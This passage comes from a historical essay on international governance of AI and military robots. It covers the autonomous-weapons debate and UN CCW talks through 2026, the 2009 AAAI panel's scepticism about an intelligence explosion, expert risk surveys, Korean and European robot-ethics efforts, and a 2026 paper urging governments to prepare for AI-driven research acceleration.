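Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University were more cautious in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Navy. They shared the aim of making robots behave better than soldiers, and suggested combining fixed rules with learning. But they warned against rushing robots into service, since large programs contain millions of lines of code that no single person understands. In 2007 an automated South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers. The report dealt mainly with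 design and risk, and left the decision to use such weapons with the armed forces that wanted them.

#### Telling civilians from fighters

Sharkey replied that no robot could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter. The law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer few criteria to put into code. Arkin's governor can apply the rules correctly and still kill a farmer if the robot's sensors misidentify his spade as a rifle.

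Suppose 100 fighters are hiding in a town of 10,000 people. A robot that recognises 95 per cent of fighters and mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for fighters would target 95 fighters and 495 civilians. More than four in five of its targets would be civilians, even though its error rates look low. Soldiers face the same problem, but they can wait, ask questions or look for a hostile act. Arkin partly avoided the problem by proposing robots for narrow tasks where few civilians are present.

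Machines have become much better at recognising objects since 2009, so this objection has weakened for tanks, but it is still strong for people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law. The law protects even a fighter once he is wounded or surrendering, and a camera may not show that he has given up.

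#### Who is responsible?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who is to blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. He argued that programmers cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, commanders cannot control its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

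A law could make the commander liable, as the Berlin statement would, but Sparrow argued that this would be unfair if the commander could not have foreseen the attack. His argument therefore applies best to machines that learn or choose targets unpredictably, and much less to a machine that does a narrow job reliably. A commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon still seems to deserve much of the blame.

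#### More wars

Sparrow's argument that robots could lower the threshold for war is the hardest for Arkin to answer, because it would hold even if robots behaved perfectly. If robots cut civilian deaths in each war by 20 per cent but made wars more than 25 per cent more frequent, more civilians would die overall. Arkin answered that any weapon that gives one side an advantage can lower the threshold. That is true, but hardly a reason to ignore the effect, whose size nobody knows.

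### Singer and the options of 2011

P. W. Singer brought these arguments to a wide audience in *Wired for War* (2009). He argued that the laws of war, mostly written in the 1940s, had not kept up. He also doubted that keeping a human "in the loop" would protect anyone if the human only approved what a computer suggested. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with a highly automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Singer thought the crew had trusted the computer too much. But the Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the airliner's climb correctly and that crew members under stress had misread it, so the case could also support Arkin's argument.

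Gary Marchant and ten co-authors, including Arkin and Lin, surveyed the options for international governance in 2011. They considered a binding treaty, codes of conduct, regular talks between officials, exchanges of information to build trust, and a framework agreement like the one Marchant had proposed for nanotechnology. They wanted the discussion to begin before armies deployed autonomous weapons. Even Arkin, the best-known defender of such robots, thought governments should talk about them.

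### The United Nations talks

Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012. The following year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely, which offered a precedent for Altmann's preventive approach. After the first meeting, in May 2014, ICRAC considered its call for discussion answered. Sauer (2014) announced in *ICRAC’s new mission statement* that it now wanted a legally binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons in all circumstances.

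CCW decisions require consensus, so any country can block a treaty, as Russia, the United States and others did in 2021. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that campaigners then wanted to negotiate elsewhere, as other campaigners had done for landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats replied that a ban would be of little use without the countries that make the weapons. The landmine treaty partly supports both views. It helped make landmines much rarer even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, but several of Russia's neighbours left it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

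The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states. In 2023 one of its committees voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the dangers named in the resolution included a possible arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, both of which ICRAC had raised fourteen years earlier. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee had just called for a treaty by 2026. Members of the CCW instead gave their experts until 2026 to draft "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots criticized this outcome in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

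#### The draft of 2026

By July 2026 the experts had a fairly detailed draft. According to the ICRC, it would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. People would have to exercise judgement and control over all other autonomous weapons, and states would have to test them in realistic and varied conditions. The draft is much closer to Arkin's position than to ICRAC's, because it would allow autonomous weapons that work predictably enough.

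The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore an earlier rule that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That rule would have excluded objects such as a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries troops but may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

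The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an unofficial transcript of a meeting the following week, where Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down". Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control autonomous weapons. Like Arkin, he claimed that these weapons had great advantages under the laws of war.

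#### The outcome in November

About 100 countries wanted binding rules when the CCW members met in Geneva that November. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Early on 21 November, the members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend making it a binding protocol but have no mandate to negotiate one now. In October, 163 states had supported such negotiations in a UN vote.

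WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

### Which proposals are still on the table?

| ICRAC's proposal in 2009 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Discuss the lower threshold for war | UN members named the danger in 2023 but have not agreed any limit |
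| Ban armed autonomous systems | The CCW is considering a partial ban and human control; ICRAC and others still want more |
| Limit the range, weapons and deployment of remote-controlled systems | Outside the CCW talks, which cover only autonomous weapons |
| Ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems | No ban; a non-binding UN resolution asks for human control of nuclear command |
| Ban robot weapons in space | No specific ban; the UN supports preventing an arms race in space |

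Governments dropped limits on remote-controlled drones from the main talks, although these were the easiest to check, probably in part because dozens of countries now own armed drones and find them useful. The ban on autonomy, which is harder to check because it depends on software, survived in a weaker form. In *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, Altmann and Suter are still working on limits for the smallest drones and ways to verify those limits.

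In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for keeping people in control of nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the American vote did not necessarily mean that the United States wanted machines to launch missiles. ICRAC's proposal was about the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and Russia has gone against it by developing Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead.

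## Why did most AI researchers and governments see no urgent need?

No superintelligent machine existed, and most of the leading AI scientists who discussed the matter in 2009 doubted that one would suddenly appear. ICRAC's founders, by contrast, could cite thousands of robots already in use in war. Officials who studied robots and AI looked about ten or twenty years ahead, and the issues they identified were product safety, jobs and military advantage.

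### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures while he was president of the AAAI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Nearly all were computer scientists, among them Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless cars, and Andrew Ng, who worked on machine learning at Stanford. The list includes no specialist in arms control and nobody from the Singularity Institute, although the panel's brief mentioned policies that might constrain how autonomous systems behave.

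Members talked by email and telephone for several months and then met at the Asilomar conference centre on 21 and 22 February 2009. On 15 July, six of them joined the chairs to present the work in an hour-long session in Pasadena, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a page from the conference programme. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", though most of the panel thought nearly the opposite. The chairs published an interim report in August, but a final report does not seem to have followed.

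One subgroup assessed popular fears about the pace and control of AI, another studied near-term problems, and a third dealt with ethics and law. The conference programme listed the second group's subject as "the nature and timing of disruptive advances" instead, so the group may have meant to make forecasts, but the interim report contains none.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The first subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explain why they felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems. The panel still saw value in research on how to understand and verify the full range of what a complex program might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work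 on how likely each kind was.

The panel took deliberate misuse by criminals or hostile governments more seriously. It recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection to guard against viruses that learn about their victims, before there was any evidence of such attacks. The subgroup on ethics and law considered who would be liable when an autonomous system did unexpected damage, and mentioned machines that might one day choose medical treatments or the targets of weapons. It also discussed robots that pretend to have feelings. It wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join this research.

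The interim report proposes no treaty, agency or other international body. It mentions hostile governments only as possible attackers, and suggests better software as the defence.

### What evidence did the panel have?

The only fact the interim report gives to support the panel's confidence is that AI had advanced more slowly than researchers had hoped. It refers to a "rationale" for scientists' comfort but doesn't explain it, and it gives no probabilities. A contributor to an online forum complained at the time that he had not yet found anything from the panel that justified its position.

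The complaint was fair. If members still needed a better definition of an intelligence explosion, they were in a poor position to assure the public that one was unlikely. Slow progress is also weak evidence against Good's argument, because he expected the acceleration to begin only once machines could design better machines. Progress could be disappointing for decades before that point and still change suddenly after it. Slow progress does support the view that the point was still far off, and so nothing had to be done that year.

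The failure of earlier forecasts also supported the panel's view. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Researchers who had watched several such forecasts fail, and had seen funding dry up afterwards, had good reason to distrust the next one. The people forecasting an intelligence explosion also had not shown that it was likely.

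The panel's different standards for its two worries are harder to defend. It wanted defences against intelligent malware before anyone had seen an example. It also recommended some research on loss of control, but alongside a campaign of reassurance. Perhaps members found malware easier to imagine because ordinary computer viruses already existed.

### The comparison with 1975

The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, chose Asilomar mainly because they thought it a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but also because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce an equally crisp report, but they thought the two situations were otherwise different. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genes,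 their field was moving fast, and a moratorium on some of the research was already in force, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

That was a reasonable description of AI in 2009. It also implies that scientists should act more like the biologists if progress became fast, though that might be harder by then. In 1975 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those in the United States depended on public money. The National Institutes of Health, which supplied much of that money, issued safety guidelines the following year, and other countries adopted similar ones without a treaty. When AI progress became fast, private companies funded most of the leading work, and no single funder could set the rules.

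### The Oxford survey

Participants in the Oxford survey of July 2008 were more worried than the panel. Besides extinction, Sandberg and Bostrom asked them about disasters that would kill at least a million or a billion people before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
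| Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from nuclear war is a tenth of the median for a billion deaths, while for AI the two are the same. Participants apparently thought that a machine able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. If they were right, there might be no smaller disaster to frighten governments into an agreement, as the Cuban Missile Crisis had done with nuclear weapons.

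A 5 per cent chance of extinction is also a "low likelihood", so the panel and the Oxford participants may have disagreed less about the odds than about what to do when the odds are low. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so a 5 per cent chance of extinction corresponds to 335 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1 per cent chance corresponds to 6.7 million. Shulman and colleagues weighed expected harm in this way, but the panel's report does not.

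Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised taking the results with a grain of salt. Their report does not state how many people answered. People tend to give a higher total when a risk is split into separate causes, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although some might have meant zero. Suppose 40 people gave a figure for AI and another 20 left the line blank because they thought there was no risk. Counting the blanks as zeros would lower the median to the 25th percentile of the 40 answers, which could be far below 5 per cent.

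In answer to a general question about what they would recommend to policymakers, several survey participants argued for nuclear disarmament. Other options included enforced global rules for biotechnology and a world body, like the UN's climate institutions, to study catastrophic risks and act on them. Even among people who took the danger seriously, there was no agreement on holding AI back. Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding AI and other emerging technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the right people had them first. A crash programme in one country could easily start the race that Shulman and Armstrong feared.

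### An American study of robots

The most relevant American document was *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), a study for the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the US government. It covers six technologies that might strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. Analysts at SRI Consulting Business Intelligence chose them from 102 candidates, and the cover carries a disclaimer that their views are not official US positions. AI was not one of the six, but it appears in the discussion of service robots as the main obstacle to making them useful.

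The analysts thought truly intelligent robots were unlikely by 2025, and did not expect robots to transform geopolitics without a massive advance in AI. They expected the largest effects to be military, and warned that terrorists might use unmanned machines. In their most optimistic scenario, robots take over skilled factory work in Japan and the United States, unemployment rises, and China's manufacturing growth slows. They advised American researchers to press ahead with AI to avoid falling behind Japan and South Korea.

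Their forecast about robots held up fairly well. But they treated AI as a component of a robot, and the large advance came in programs that have no body. None of the developments they suggested watching, such as a toy robot learning to do a useful household job, would have given warning of that advance.

The section on robots mentions international standards, but only as a sign that the market was maturing. The analysts did consider international control of research in the chapter on technology to slow ageing. In one scenario, governments try to restrict dangerous experiments and the scientists move to a country whose authorities choose to ignore the work. This is very close to Vinge's argument about AI. The analysts evidently either did not consider that AI research might raise the same problem or did not think it worth including.

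### Robot ethics in South Korea and Europe

South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced a Robot Ethics Charter in March 2007. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reports that it would cover robot development, users' behaviour, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code* (2007) describes a task force of twelve, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, who were to protect people from harm and robots from abuse. The task force was likely to follow Asimov's three laws. The ministry planned to publish the charter online that June and print it in primary-school textbooks.

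The charter was part of South Korea's industrial policy. The country was spending $80 million a year on robot research and expected every family to own a robot by 2020. One of the people involved said the charter was meant to help humans and robots coexist, not to restrict the industry. Military robots would need separate rules, although the country had just unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun for its northern border. A student who spoke to Reuters feared that the charter would slow development, but the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr argued in *Minding The Machines* (2007) that the more important question was whether robots should take over human roles at all.

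None of the reports mentions an agreement with other countries. The government could issue a charter under a 2008 law on intelligent robots, but it does not seem to have adopted a final version in the years that followed.

The European document, *Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio 2006), is more thorough. It came out of a workshop that EURON, an EU-funded network of robotics researchers, held in Genoa in early 2006, and more than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to it. Veruggio predicted that robots would be the first alien intelligence humanity had met, but he and his colleagues covered only the next ten years and the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. They considered it premature to discuss machines with consciousness or free will.

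The roadmap did call for international rules. It proposed that standards committees study common technical and legal requirements for commercial robots. It also recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee correct behaviour, and that each robot have a serial number, like a car, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. For military robots, it recommended public debate and working groups on compliance with existing international regulations. It did not propose a ban, a treaty or an inspectorate. Serial numbers and recorders would still suit a stricter regime, because accident investigators need to know which machine did what.

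Veruggio, who coined the word "roboethics", thought even the Korean plan was too early. In *Model behaviour*, he said that a charter ought to contain answers, but the field was still trying to identify the real questions.

Looking only ten or twenty years ahead makes sense for product rules, which a government can change fairly quickly, but it works badly for treaties. A study that looks ten years ahead would not cover a danger expected in 2030 until 2020. If a treaty then took twenty years to negotiate and bring into force, which is within Glenn's estimate for one on artificial general intelligence, it would take effect in 2040, ten years too late.

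### How opinion moved

About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that its members had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency, and that they had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could plan and reason but had to be told what was around them. He credited the new ability largely to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He admitted that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

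This admission considerably weakens the panel's assurances. The field had failed to foresee its own most important advance only a few years ahead, so it was not in a position to rule out surprises over several decades. Part of the evidence was already available. In June 2009 Ng and two colleagues reported that graphics chips could train some neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor, though perhaps no committee could have recognised how much that would matter.

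Selman found no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain their experiments and ban the most dangerous ones. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition or self-driving car software. He preferred to build safeguards into the machines, including separate programs to monitor the main one. Like Omohundro's remedy, this would not constrain builders who left the safeguards out.

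*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) explained that many of the panel's questions were too large for a single meeting, so Stanford would host a programme that would produce a new report every five years for a century. Loss of control was one of eighteen suggested topics. Horvitz wanted researchers to address people's anxieties "even if they are unwarranted", and worried that fear might slow useful work. He expected the harm from delays, for instance in bringing AI into hospitals, to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. The programme's first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

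Surveys from these years show that many experts already expected large changes, though not sudden ones. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, but only a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. Two of the groups came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on general-purpose AI, and were probably more interested in such questions than most researchers.

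In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 53 per cent of respondents rated the chance of an intelligence explosion as about even or better. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, slightly overstates this result as "at least 50 per cent", since one of the ranges respondents could choose ran from 41 to 60 per cent. The question asked them to suppose that AI was already doing nearly all research and development, but even so, it is hard to imagine the 2009 panel giving that answer.

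#### The paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Horvitz signed a warning about the outcome his panel had considered unlikely. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges heads of government to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Horvitz, Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

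The mechanism is the one Shulman and colleagues described in 2009. Copied programs would add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. Unlike the panel, Chan and colleagues could cite measurements. Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's internal research and development under only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely did tasks that would take its staff days.

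Both reports come from companies that profit from seeming to be ahead, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its figure. The share of tasks AI does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times faster, but at 26 per cent it would go only about 1.35 times faster. Chan and colleagues think the feedback could overcome such frictions, but according to InfoCom they accept that hardware limits, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate might slow or prevent an explosion.

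Their recommendations go well beyond the panel's. They want auditors inside the leading companies, a limit on how fast AI's abilities grow, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. They want governments to share information about incidents with each other and to clarify how deterrence would work, so that nobody escalates by mistake. They also want international agreements to slow progress if necessary, and tools for verifying those agreements, developed in advance. They do not list a new agency with the powers Hughes wanted.

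The signatories chose to sign, so the paper cannot show what most researchers believe. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, did not take part. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers still disagree about how to interpret the same facts. Some see the use of AI for AI research as the start of Good's feedback loop. Others think it is more like the move from paper to spreadsheets, which made people faster but left them in charge of the work.
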